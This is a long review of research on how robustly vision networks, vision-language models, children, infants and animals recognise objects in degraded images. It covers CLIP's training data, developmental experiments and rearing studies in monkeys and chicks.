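These results favour the idea that varied data teaches general features, but they do not rule out that the networks learned from similar images in their training data. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist on the web, and if one picture in a million were a photo mosaic, a collection of two billion would include 2,000 of them. Mintun and colleagues' experiments with impulse noise suggest that a small share of relevant examples can be enough.

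Training directly on the distortions still helped a lot. One large vision transformer, first trained on about two billion LAION images, got 99.8% right on clean pictures but averaged 57.2% on the six distortions, a relative robustness of 0.57. After Li and colleagues trained it further on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions, its average rose to 87.7%. The distorted images therefore contained much more usable information than the model could extract after training on web images alone.

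### Vision-language models

Many recent systems combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. Li and colleagues tested two such commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and report that both had significant difficulty with the distorted images.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) later found large losses in smaller vision-language models too. The four models it tested were between 92.5% and 94.2% accurate on clean inputs. Their accuracy held up fairly well under moderate blur but collapsed under heavy blur. When the accompanying retrieved text was also noisy, accuracy fell to between 41.3% and 59.9%. These lower figures don't measure visual robustness, because the text caused the steepest losses.

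Accuracy can also exaggerate how well such a model sees. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) increasingly blurred the images in twelve sets of questions. The strongest blur lowered average accuracy by 12.4 percentage points for LLaVA-7B, 22.8 for Qwen-3B and 28.4 for Qwen-7B. But many answers stayed the same even when the outlines of objects were indistinguishable, and a high proportion of those answers were correct. LLaVA-7B, which lost the least accuracy, also kept more of its original answers than the other two. A model can therefore appear robust because it relies on the question or on general knowledge and makes little use of the picture. This is less of a problem in the 16-category experiments, where every trial has the same answer options and the image is the only clue.

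The design of a vision-language model also affects how well it copes with degraded images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested several models on images with noise, blur and snow. The component that converts visual information into a form the language model can use was more robust in the BLIP models than in the LLaVA models. *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (2025) found that models with high image captioning scores on clean images did not necessarily keep them on noisy ones.

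The best image classifiers can match people on many degradations, but systems that describe pictures or answer questions about them will not necessarily do so. Researchers need to test dark photographs separately. To compare vision-language models with people, they would also need human answers to the same questions about the same degraded images.

### The source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP differs from a standard network in several ways, any of which could have made it more robust. It is trained to match each image with its caption rather than with the captions of other images. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the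 kinds of image in it, the captions, the texts used for classification, and the loss function.

They measured *effective robustness*, which is how much better a model does on a changed test set than ImageNet-trained networks with the same ordinary accuracy would. In symbols, it is

ρ = acc<sub>2</sub> − β(acc<sub>1</sub>),

where acc<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, acc<sub>2</sub> is accuracy on the changed set, and β is the trend fitted to the ImageNet-trained networks. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test photographs, most of these networks lose about 12 percentage points, whereas CLIP loses about 6. If both start at 75%, the trend predicts 63%, CLIP gets 69%, and its effective robustness is 6 points.

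To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one network on these images with their captions, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. The two networks followed much the same trend, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

They then turned to about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, on which CLIP training does give higher effective robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then trained it further to classify the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. This network got 35.7% right on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the changed test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions got 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were 53% as accurate on the changed test sets as on ImageNet.

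Varying the classification texts in more than a hundred ways had no real effect on robustness, and neither did training on ImageNet alone with similar loss functions. Earlier research had found that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kinds of image in its training set. Captions helped indirectly, because they made it possible to use varied images without consistent labels.

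However, the changed test sets contained new photographs, sketches, artworks, and objects in unusual positions or settings, and Fang and colleagues deliberately left out artificial noise and blur. Their conclusion may not fully apply to those degradations, since the ResNet-50 version of CLIP did poorly on them in the 2021 tests. Fang and colleagues also did not establish which property of varied data is responsible.

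### Removing images similar to the tests

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether CLIP does well because its training set contains images very similar to the test images. About 3.1% of the sketches in the ImageNet-Sketch test had near duplicates in a LAION collection of 400 million images, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP got about 69% of the duplicated sketches right, but only 35% of those without a similar picture in the collection.

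The researchers first removed repeated images from the collection, which left about 200 million, and added ImageNet's own training photographs. They used an existing CLIP model to measure the similarity between images, and filtered the collection in three steps:

1. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
2. They deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test image than that one.
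3. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what remained.

For example, if the ImageNet picture closest to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that. The remaining LAION pictures were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's were.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this filtering removed 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the collection, and CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary images, would be expected to get about 14%, so the very similar pictures accounted for only about 5 percentage points of CLIP's original 36-point lead. On a set of artworks and other renditions, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Filtering the collection for six test sets at once removed 12.4 million pictures, and CLIP still got 44.1% of the sketches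 right.

The result seems to favour general features, but the filter did not remove every image in a given style. A sketch of a cat could stay in the collection if it was not too similar to any test sketch. CLIP could then have learned how sketches represent animals and combined this with what it learned from photographs of dogs to recognise sketches of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention this possibility.

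### Removing drawings and paintings

A second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), tried to remove the style itself. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images were photographs and realistic computer graphics that preserved fine texture, while renditions were mostly sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and applied the classifiers to the collection of 200 million images.

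They estimated that 13.9% of the collection were renditions, compared with 1.2% of ImageNet's training set. With a stricter setting, meant to keep only clear cases, the estimate was 7.9%, or about 16 million pictures. The set that the earlier study had filtered for six tests at once still contained at least 6.4% renditions, or 12 million pictures. The earlier models had therefore trained on millions of drawings and paintings despite the filtering.

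Mayilvahanan and colleagues built a set of 57 million natural images from the clear cases and trained CLIP on it. This model did noticeably worse on renditions than CLIP models trained on the mixed collection. They conclude that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came from training on those styles.

Together, the filtering studies suggest that CLIP needed to train on drawings and other renditions, but not on close copies of the test sketches. This fits Hasson and colleagues' direct-fit account.

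Neither study tested noise or blur, and neither removed degraded photographs from the training set. The classifiers could count a grainy or dim photograph as natural if its texture was still visible. They might not count a heavily blurred one as natural, because its fine texture was gone, but they were not designed to detect blur. If noise and blur behave like style, removing all degraded photographs should make large models much less robust. This prediction is plausible, but the filtering studies did not establish it.

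### Evolution and experience

In the two-by-two design, a large model trained on web images that include noisy and blurred ones belongs with learners that have experience of degraded images but little inherited structure. Its success therefore cannot show that clean images alone would be enough for robustness, even if nobody added the degraded ones deliberately.

These models show that biological evolution is not necessary for human-level accuracy on many degraded images. According to Machine Learning for Science (2022), a research blog, none of the most successful models in the 2021 comparison was particularly biologically realistic. Large training sets appeared to help much more than learning methods inspired by biology.

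This supports the data explanation but does not show how people become robust. The models make different errors from people, which suggests that people may become robust in another way. The models were also trained on hundreds of millions of images, and children may need far fewer.

### A training set without degraded images

To separate exposure to degraded images from the benefits of varied data, researchers would need a collection as large and varied as LAION but without the degradations in the test. Deleting pictures that resemble particular test images would not be enough. For a test of noise and blur, they would have to remove:

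- all photographs with visible grain, blur, fog, low contrast or poor lighting, whatever objects they show;
- pictures with digital damage, such as strong compression, pixelation or enlargement from a very small file;
- pictures that are sharp in one place but degraded elsewhere, such as portraits with a blurred background;
- artificial effects that resemble the test degradations, including film-grain filters and overlaid copies of an image;
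- any blur, noise or change of contrast that the training program itself adds.

They would also have to start with random parameters, because a network already trained on an unfiltered collection would retain the effects of that training.

Blur would be especially hard to remove, because so many ordinary photographs have something out of focus. Researchers might have to crop photographs to their sharp parts or use computer-generated scenes, and either would change the images in other ways too. The filter would also need to be very accurate. The strict setting for natural images in the style study was designed to be right 98% of the time. If 2% of the 57 million selected images were wrong, more than a million unwanted pictures would remain, and a network might learn a good deal from them.

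Removing dark pictures would also remove many owls, fireworks and street scenes at night. A fair comparison would therefore need a control collection of the same size, with the same mix of objects and styles, that still included degraded photographs. If networks trained on the two collections were equally robust to noise and blur, varied clean images would be enough to produce that robustness. If the network trained on the filtered collection did about as badly as a standard network, the robustness of large models would depend on training with degraded images.

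## Robustness in infants and children

If robustness builds up slowly with practice, degrading a picture should cost a young child far more accuracy than it costs an adult.

### Children from the age of four

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested nine adults and 146 children aged 4 to 15 from schools in Bern, collecting 23,474 trials. Forty-eight children saw photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, 46 saw eidolons, and 52 saw pictures in which shape and texture conflict. Three adults took part in each experiment.

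The researchers adapted the 16-category task from the adult experiments. Each picture appeared for 300 ms instead of 200 ms, followed by a noise mask. Children then pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet, with no time limit, and an experimenter clicked the answer for them. The task was presented as a game in which each child trained a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide, and the experimenter explained the noise by saying somebody had spilled salt and pepper. Children could stop after any block of 20 pictures.

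The noise turned 0, 10, 20 or 35% of the pixels black or white. The eidolons had full coherence and a reach of 0, 4, 8 or 16. The table shows accuracy at the lowest and highest levels, and the relative robustness (RR) calculated from the two. The ResNeXt network was trained on ImageNet, and the SWAG network on 3.6 billion images.

| Observer | No noise | 35% noise | RR | Reach 0 | Reach 16 | RR |
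|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 70.6% | 30.6% | 0.43 | 77.2% | 29.3% | 0.38 |
| Ages 7–9 | 90.7% | 45.4% | 0.50 | 91.5% | 42.9% | 0.47 |
| Ages 10–12 | 93.0% | 45.7% | 0.49 | 93.8% | 45.1% | 0.48 |
| Ages 13–15 | 94.4% | 50.9% | 0.54 | 96.2% | 52.9% | 0.55 |
| Adults | 95.8% | 52.9% | 0.55 | 98.8% | 54.6% | 0.55 |
| ResNeXt | 98.8% | 7.5% | 0.08 | 98.8% | 26.3% | 0.27 |
| SWAG | 100% | 76.3% | 0.76 | 100% | 22.5% | 0.23 |

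Huber and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that human robustness is "essentially in place by the age of five". At 20% noise, the youngest children, aged four to six, kept 82% of their clean accuracy and adults kept 75%, but at the highest levels the children were clearly less robust than adults. Averaged over the two higher levels of both distortions, relative robustness was 0.59 for the youngest group and 0.69 for adults, or 0.55 and 0.67 after correcting for guessing. By either measure, the youngest children had more than four-fifths of an adult's relative robustness.

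The shortfall at the highest levels is probably real, although the published error bars are not a reliable way to judge it. Huber and colleagues give the youngest group's accuracy in the strongest noise as 30.6% ± 2.4 points and call this a 95% interval. With 310 trials, one standard error is √(0.306 × 0.694/310), or 2.6 points, so the interval should be about ± 5 points. Using standard errors calculated from the numbers of trials, the youngest children and adults differ in relative robustness by about 2.2 standard errors for the strongest noise and 3.6 for the strongest eidolons. The true uncertainty is greater, because individual children differ and the groups were small.

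The youngest children's lower accuracy on clean pictures came mostly from a few categories. They recognised airplanes nearly as well as adults, but got only 36% of clocks right, against 97% for adults. Huber and colleagues infer that older children have learned more categories rather than switched to a different way of seeing. Weak knowledge of some categories may also have lowered the youngest group's relative robustness, since a child who barely knows what clocks look like will probably fail on them first when noise is added. The choice of pictures also favoured adults, because the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments.

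Even the youngest children did far better in strong noise than the two networks trained on ImageNet. SWAG did better than adults in noise, but none of the five networks scored higher than the youngest children on the strongest eidolons.

### Shape bias and shared errors

Children aged 4 to 6 had a shape bias of 0.88, which rose gradually to 0.97 in adults. The networks ranged from 0.08 to 0.57. Children thus rely on outlines much as adults do, at an age when they still confuse some of the categories. (Developmental psychologists also use "shape bias" for a different tendency, young children's habit of extending a new name to other objects of the same shape.)

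People of different ages also make mistakes on many of the same pictures. In the noise experiment, average error consistency on degraded images was 0.36 between age groups and 0.13 between people and networks. Agreement between people grew stronger as the noise increased.

Part of the difference comes from the low accuracy of the weakest networks, which limits how high kappa can be. In the strongest noise, adults got 53% right and VGG-19, the other ImageNet network, got 7.5%. Even if adults had recognised every image that VGG-19 got right, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.13. The limit for adults and the youngest children was about 0.56. But the 2021 comparison of 52 models found low error consistency even in networks that were as accurate as people, so low accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

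### An estimate of childhood visual experience

To compare children's experience with a network's training, Huber and colleagues counted fixations, the brief pauses of the eyes during which people take in most visual information. Their formula is

*N* = *T* × *r*,

where *T* is the number of seconds a person has been awake since birth and *r* is the number of fixations per second. For children with an average age of 5.1 years, they put *T* at 99.4 million seconds, or about 27,600 hours. Children of that age, inspecting pictures in an earlier study, held each fixation for about 390 ms, so *r* is 1/0.39, or 2.56. The product is about 254 million fixations.

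Successive fixations often land on much the same scene, so the researchers also divided the total by 3 (roughly one new image a second) and by 24 (one about every eight seconds).

| Age group | Every fixation | One a second | One every eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 254 million | 85 million | 10.6 million |
| 7–9 | 405 million | 135 million | 16.9 million |
| 10–12 | 571 million | 190 million | 23.8 million |
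| 13–15 | 779 million | 259 million | 32.4 million |
| Adults | 2,024 million | 675 million | 84.3 million |

They give an even lower minimum of 4.2 million images for the youngest group, which they describe as one new image a minute. But they calculated it by dividing the number of fixations by 60, and a young child makes 60 fixations in only about 23 seconds. One new image a minute would give 1.7 million.

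The waking time also looks too high. It implies that the youngest group had been awake for an average of 14.7 hours a day since birth, but Huber and colleagues themselves give a figure of 11.5 hours a day for infants in their first year. An average of 12.5 hours would lower all the youngest group's totals by about 15%.

*Incorporating simulated spatial context information improves the effectiveness of contrastive learning models* separately estimates that children make about 90 million fixations by the age of two, at 1.4 a second. This total assumes that children never sleep, because two years contain only 63 million seconds. With 12 waking hours a day, the same rate gives about 44 million. Errors of this size matter less than the choice of what to count as an image.

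### What counts as one image

A network's experience can also be counted in two ways, as the number of different images in its training set or as that number multiplied by the number of passes through the set. Accuracy in this table is the average over the two higher levels of noise and eidolon distortion.

| Network | Different images | Images processed | Accuracy on degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
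| VGG-19 | 1.28 million | 95 million | 13% |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 115 million | 28% |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million | 51% |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million | 49% |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | 66% |

On the same measure, the youngest children scored 43%, those aged 13 to 15 scored 64%, and adults scored 67%. SWAG was about as accurate as the teenagers, but it needed more input. It had processed 7.2 billion images, at least nine times the teenagers' maximum of 779 million fixations. If the teenagers saw one new image a second, the network needed 28 times as much input as they did.

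Whether BiT-M used more images than a child depends almost entirely on how they are counted. Its score of 51% falls between that of the youngest group and the 56% of children aged 7 to 9, so a child of about seven should do equally well. By interpolation, such a child has made about 350 million fixations, or seen about 14.5 million images if a new one is counted only every eight seconds. BiT-M used about a twenty-fifth as many images as the child if only different images count for BiT-M and every fixation counts for the child, but about 29 times as many if every repetition counts for BiT-M and the child's images are counted at eight-second intervals.

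Both extreme comparisons are unfair, so Huber and colleagues recommend comparing the total number of images a model processed, including repeats, with the two higher human estimates, and the number of different images with the two lower ones. On this basis, BiT-M used one to four times as many images as the seven-year-old. Human learning therefore looks much more efficient than SWAG's but only slightly more efficient than BiT-M's, if at all.

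Image totals also don't measure how varied the images are or how many are degraded. Recordings from head-mounted cameras indicate that toddlers see a few objects again and again, so a child's millions of images contain much less variety than a web collection of the same size. But a child can see an object from many angles by turning it over or walking round it. ResNeXt processed 115 million images, almost none of them grainy, whereas a five-year-old has seen a great many in poor light. If 1% of the child's images were dim or blurred, that would be 850,000 at one image a second.

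A network trained on the right degraded images doesn't need billions of them. The specialist networks of 2018 outperformed adults on the degradations they were trained on, after processing fewer images than a five-year-old has seen, counting one image per second. These networks usually failed on other kinds of degradation, so we need to explain how children's robustness extends to distortions they have hardly seen, such as eidolons.

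### Broken and missing outlines

Even younger children can recognise objects from a brief view of an incomplete outline. *Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024) tested 128 children aged 3 to 5. Each child saw outline drawings that were all complete, all perturbed (with disrupted contours) or all missing parts of their contours. Each drawing appeared for 100 to 300 ms, with a mask before and after it, and the child chose between two possible objects.

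Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance with every type of drawing at every duration. Three-year-olds did so at every duration when the outline was complete, but only at 200 ms when it was perturbed and at 250 ms when parts were missing. *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), the journal article on this research, reports that children succeeded at 100 ms from the age of three, under sparse and disrupted viewing conditions.

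Ayzenberg and Lourenco gave the same drawings to several networks. They trained a classifier on each network's responses to ordinary photographs, using between 5 and 300 images of each object, and kept the best result. Networks with feedback connections generally did better than those without, and networks trained on restyled pictures did better than those trained on the originals. The networks matched three-year-olds mainly at the shortest display times or on drawings with deleted contours, and rarely matched older children.

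In the 2025 results, the only models that matched the children had been trained on more examples of objects than a child could possibly see. Models trained on that much could also outperform the children, according to Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025). Vlad Ayzenberg, who led the research, concludes that human vision is "far more data efficient" than current AI.

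The comparison is partly a test of how well networks cope without texture, because even a complete outline has none. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* describes a similar task that 50 people and 1,038 networks performed with fragmented outlines. Every network did far worse than people, and some had trouble even with complete outlines, though all were perfect on colour photographs. A child can therefore beat a network on broken outlines because the network is poor at recognising any outline. Children can also beat chance while recognising few of the drawings, because there are only two answers to choose from. A child who recognises 20% of the drawings and guesses the rest will get 60% right on average.

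### Recognition that matures around the age of ten

Other degraded pictures remain much harder for children than for adults until late childhood. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, Milne, Lisi and colleagues (2024) tested 13 adults and 72 children aged 4 to 12 with two-tone images, which they made by blurring greyscale photographs and then turning every pixel black or white. In these images, the edge of a shadow can look just like the edge of an object, so viewers have to work out which is which.

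All age groups named the original photographs about equally well, and the researchers left out the few that a participant could not name. Leaving these out controls for knowledge of the objects more directly than dividing by clean accuracy does. Children aged 4 to 5 and 7 to 9 still named fewer two-tone images than adults did, while those aged 10 to 12 were close to adults.

Milne and colleagues then showed each photograph and let it fade back into its two-tone version. Adults could now point to details in the two-tone image, whether or not they had recognised it before, but the youngest children often still could not. When asked to find a cowboy's hat, many of them pointed to another hat-like shape, even though they had just seen where the hat was.

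In this task, NASNet-Large, a standard network trained on ImageNet, identified about as many two-tone images as the youngest children, who were four and five years old. The older network AlexNet identified none.

Milne and colleagues also cite earlier research in which recognition in noise, clutter and unusual lighting did not reach adult levels until at least age ten. Much of the apparent disagreement with the Bern results comes from how performance is measured. In the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy rose from 31% in the youngest group to 45% at ages 7 to 9, and was still rising slightly after age 12. Relative robustness rose less, because accuracy on clean pictures also improved. Two-tone images may also need a different skill, since viewers must use knowledge of the object to decide which edges matter.

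Several other abilities that could help with degraded pictures develop late. *Parallel developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings* reports that older children make better use of the informative details in a drawing, even among children who made almost no mistakes with photographs. In *Earlier Development of Analytical than Holistic Object Recognition in Adolescence*, children aged 7 to 11 recognised objects by their parts but showed no sign of the holistic recognition that adults also use. Short displays may also make recognition harder for children. *How much can children see and report about their experience* suggests that five- and six-year-olds perceive natural scenes about as well as adults when the scenes are shown for 267 ms, but perhaps not when they are shown for 133 ms.

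Late development does not by itself favour practice over evolution. Milne and colleagues think that adults interpret two-tone images using signals sent from higher brain areas to the early visual cortex. Brain scans indicate that the long-range connections that may carry these signals strengthen throughout the first ten years of life. They could do so on an inherited timetable or in response to visual experience.

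### Infants and toddlers

Very young infants can tell kinds of object apart, but this is not the same as recognising them in degraded images. Henry's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* describes a study in which Cliona O'Doherty and colleagues scanned the brains of 130 two-month-olds looking at pictures from 12 categories, such as animals and trees. They scanned 65 of the infants again at nine months. The researchers could predict a picture's category from an infant's brain activity at two months, and the patterns of activity resembled those of adults.

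The experiment compared categories, not clear and degraded versions of the same picture, so it does not measure robustness. Infants of that age see poorly, which suggests that a coarse image is enough to produce different brain responses to an animal and a tree. But a computer can detect such a difference in brain activity even if the infant can't use it to recognise anything. Experiments on how infants respond to changes in lighting are closer to a test of robustness, though only for that one kind of change.

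Toddlers can give clearer answers by choosing a picture. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes a task in which a child hears a name and picks the matching object from a small set. The pictures come from eight familiar categories and may be realistic, blurred, reduced to a silhouette, built from simple solid shapes, or cut down to a few patches of detail. Children did about as well with silhouettes as with realistic pictures, and worse with the other three kinds.

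This comparison of blurred and clear pictures is partly a test of robustness. It indicates that toddlers already rely on overall shape but are less accurate when pictures are blurred. Blur makes adults less accurate too, so researchers would need to compare both groups' scores on the same blurred pictures to find out whether this kind of robustness improves after toddlerhood.

### Experience before the age of four

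Most of the evidence from children counts against the idea that robustness builds up slowly over decades of experience. Between the ages of about 5 and 14, the total time a child has spent awake nearly triples, but average relative robustness to noise and eidolons in the Bern experiments rose only from 0.59 to 0.67. The average adult in those experiments had spent about six times as long awake as the youngest children and reached 0.69.

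A learner that improves quickly at first and then levels off would also show flat results after the age of five. ResNet-50's accuracy in the 2021 tests followed a similar pattern as its training set grew. If children learn this way, most of the change happens before they are old enough for a test that uses 16 icons and a noise mask.

Four-year-olds have had plenty of time to gain experience with degraded images. At 12 waking hours a day, a child has been awake for about 17,500 hours by the fourth birthday and has seen it get dark on nearly 1,500 evenings. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that four-year-olds are "already quite old by the standards of developmental research". They did not test younger children because doing so would have required a different method and weakened the comparison with adults.

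Four-year-olds can hardly have practised on eidolons or salt-and-pepper noise, so they must either have applied what they learned from other images or have inherited some general ability. But the experiments included no fog, darkness or ordinary blur, so they leave open whether evolution prepared children for these in particular.

### Better data, inherited biases or replay

Huber and colleagues suggest three reasons why children might need less data than networks to become robust, and all three could be true.

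First, children may have better data, partly because they choose where to look and can touch what they see. Huber and colleagues cite a network trained on both vision and touch that was less sensitive to changes of viewpoint than one trained on vision alone. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* reports that networks got better at recognising objects from new viewpoints when trained on what toddlers looked at during play than when trained on what adults looked at. Both results concern viewpoint, not noise or blur, and neither shows that better data would be enough. Huber and colleagues also cite an estimate that networks of recent design would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match human object recognition.

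The second possibility is that children inherit biases, such as an intuitive grasp of physics. Huber and colleagues argue in a footnote that natural selection should have favoured efficient learning. Finding food and avoiding predators in darkness, rain or fog is vital, and no child can collect as many images as the most robust networks need. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that children would otherwise have to learn as those networks do, from billions of images that nobody selected for the purpose. The specialist networks needed far fewer images, at least for the types of degradation they were trained on. Any inherited bias would also depend on experience, because a child has to learn what a clock looks like before a grasp of lighting can help them recognise one in the dark.

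The last candidate is offline replay, or learning from recombined memories in dreams and imagination. Huber and colleagues describe a model by Deperrois and colleagues that alternates between waking and sleeping phases. In one sleeping phase, it practises on altered versions of images it has already seen, a form of data augmentation. In the other, it learns from new images made by mixing several stored ones. These phases improved the model's robustness. If children do something similar, people may depend on large amounts of data after all, most of which they generate themselves. The Bern experiments cannot test this, because the estimate includes only images that reach the eyes.

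## Animals and people raised with altered vision

Older children have more visual experience than younger ones and are also more physically mature, so comparing age groups can't show which makes vision more robust. Researchers can separate experience from maturation by changing what a young animal sees, since the animal still has the eyes, wiring and learning rules its species evolved. An ability that develops anyway did not depend on the missing experience, but if it fails to develop, the experience was probably necessary, although unusual rearing can also damage the visual system.

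Raising animals with altered vision is the most direct test available, because the animals have inherited structure but lack a particular kind of experience, a combination that neither adults nor standard networks provide. Nobody could ethically raise children this way, but some babies are born with cataracts, which cloud the lens, and see clearly only after surgery. Their later vision gives some idea of what early experience contributes in people.

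### Colour under changing light

Sugita (2004) raised four macaques from the age of one month to one year in a room lit by a single wavelength at a time. Sugita changed the wavelength at random every minute so that the light would stimulate all three types of cone, the eye's colour receptors. Four other monkeys grew up under sunlight and fluorescent lamps.

Single-wavelength light removes the information that colour constancy depends on. The signal in a cone of type *k* is

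*C<sub>k</sub>* = Σ<sub>λ</sub> *E*(λ) *R*(λ) *S<sub>k</sub>*(λ),

where *E* is the strength of the light at each wavelength λ, *R* is the share of it that the surface reflects, and *S<sub>k</sub>* is the cone's sensitivity. When the light has only one wavelength, the sum has only one term, and the ratio between two cone types is the ratio of their sensitivities, whatever the surface. Suppose these sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.4. A surface that reflects half the light gives signals of 0.40 and 0.20, and one that reflects a tenth gives 0.08 and 0.04. The ratio is 2 in both cases, so the surfaces differ in brightness but not in hue. In ordinary light, a red apple and a green leaf have different ratios at the same moment. When the light reddens at sunset, both ratios shift in the same direction, and an observer who compares them can allow for the change. The monkeys in the experimental room never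 had two hues to compare.

Bower reports in *Lighting Up the Rainbow* that all eight monkeys learned within three days to match black, white or grey rectangles, and within another three to match blue, green, yellow or red ones under equal illumination. When the illumination changed, the normally raised monkeys still recognised the colours, but the others usually could not identify a colour they had just seen. This problem persisted through ten days of training and three weeks of further testing, and remained nine months after these monkeys had moved to a room with normal light. Their judgments of which colours were similar also differed from those of normal monkeys.

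The deprived monkeys could match colours under steady light, so their cones must have been working. Brian Wandell, a vision researcher at Stanford University, concluded that the brain plays a large part in judging colour under different lights. The experiment is strong evidence that inherited structure alone does not produce colour constancy. It also suggests that practice with changing light is not enough, because these monkeys had seen the illumination change hundreds of times a day but lacked light from which they could learn how surfaces keep their colours.

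Unlike the ability tested in the lighting experiment, some abilities develop without the relevant experience, including the preference for faces that Zador mentions. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) found this preference in infant monkeys that had seen no faces for 6 to 24 months. The monkeys could also tell individual faces apart, both human and monkey. After a month of seeing only human or only monkey faces, they could still tell faces of that species apart but had marked difficulty with the other, so experience had narrowed an ability they already had.

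### Light from above

A disk that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. People usually see a bump because they assume that light comes from above. This assumption helps them interpret shading in poorly lit or otherwise ambiguous scenes. It could be inherited, since the sun has been overhead throughout evolution, or learned, since it is also overhead throughout life.

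To test whether chickens inherit or learn the assumption that light comes from above, Hershberger (1970) raised them in an environment lit from below. After they had learned to distinguish bumps from dents, he tested how they interpreted shading. They responded as though the light came from above. The assumption therefore appears to be inherited in chickens, and growing up under the opposite lighting does not reverse it. This is one of the clearest results in favour of natural tuning, although it concerns the shape of a surface and not the recognition of objects in bad light.

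People's assumption that light comes from above is easier to change. In *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) let adults touch shaded shapes while looking at them. The shapes felt as they should if the light came from a different direction, and the adults' interpretation of shading shifted towards that direction. The change carried over to a different task, so they had not just memorised the shapes. According to a review by Seriès and Seitz, it is still unclear how quickly such assumptions change and within what limits.

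The assumption that light comes from above could be innate even though adults can adjust it. Infants seem to start using shading to judge depth between five and seven months of age, which leaves time for learning but is also compatible with an inherited timetable. Repeating Hershberger's experiment in humans would mean raising children under light from below, so the origin of the assumption in people is likely to stay uncertain.

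### What infants see before constancy

Young infants can detect changes in lighting that adults overlook. In *Pre-constancy Vision in Infants*, Yang, Kanazawa and colleagues (2015) used computer-generated images of one three-dimensional object. The study involved 42 babies aged 3 to 8 months, according to *What do babies see that adults no longer can*, an account by the eye clinic ICR.

Scientific American's *What Little Babies See That You No Longer Can* explains the comparison with three pictures of a snail. Two show a glossy snail under different lighting and look almost identical to adults, although their pixels differ greatly. In the third, the snail looks matte. Adults notice this at once, even though the third picture's pixels are closer to those of one glossy picture than the two glossy pictures' pixels are to each other. The youngest infants, at three to four months, could detect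 the change of lighting but not the change of surface. Infants lost the first ability after about five months and gained the second at seven or eight months.

Constancy therefore seems to involve losing access to some of the information in the image. This helps explain why it is useful with degraded images, because a viewer who ignores the effects of lighting has fewer irrelevant differences to handle. Infants can also allow for shadows by the same age. Sato, Kanazawa and Yamaguchi (2017) found in *Infants' perception of lightness changes related to cast shadows* that infants of seven to eight months judge the lightness of an object in shadow as if they assumed that shadows dim surfaces.

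These findings alone don't show that infants learn constancy, because the retina and brain mature as infants gain experience. At 11.5 waking hours a day, a seven-month-old has been awake for about 2,400 hours. Some studies have also found rudimentary colour constancy in infants, so different forms of constancy may develop at different ages. For colour constancy, learning is the more likely explanation, because Sugita's monkeys matured for a year without acquiring it.

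### Newborn chicks and their networks

Chickens are useful for studying object recognition because they can walk and choose where to go soon after hatching. In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations at the onset of visual object experience*, Wood (2013) raised chicks with a single virtual object for their first week, as in the study by Pandey and colleagues. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from a new angle and another a different object. A chick that recognised its object would spend more time near it. The chicks recognised the object across large changes in its appearance, although they had never seen any other object from several sides.

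How well chicks learned to recognise an object depended on how it moved. In *The development of invariant object recognition requires visual experience with temporally smooth objects*, Wood and Wood (2018) raised some chicks with an object whose appearance changed smoothly and others with one whose appearance changed abruptly. The second group was less able to distinguish the object from others and to recognise it from new viewpoints. This fits an inherited learning rule by which chicks treat images that follow one another closely as views of the same thing. Such a rule works in the normal world but fails when objects suddenly jump to a new orientation.

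Networks can learn in a similar way from similar images. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood simulated the chambers in a video-game engine and recorded what a chick moving through them would see. They trained vision transformers on these first-person views without labels, using closeness in time as the teaching signal. The trained networks solved the same recognition task as the chicks. Transformers lack the sliding filters of convolutional networks, so they start with less built-in knowledge of images. A general learning rule and a week of orderly experience may therefore be enough to recognise an object from new angles.

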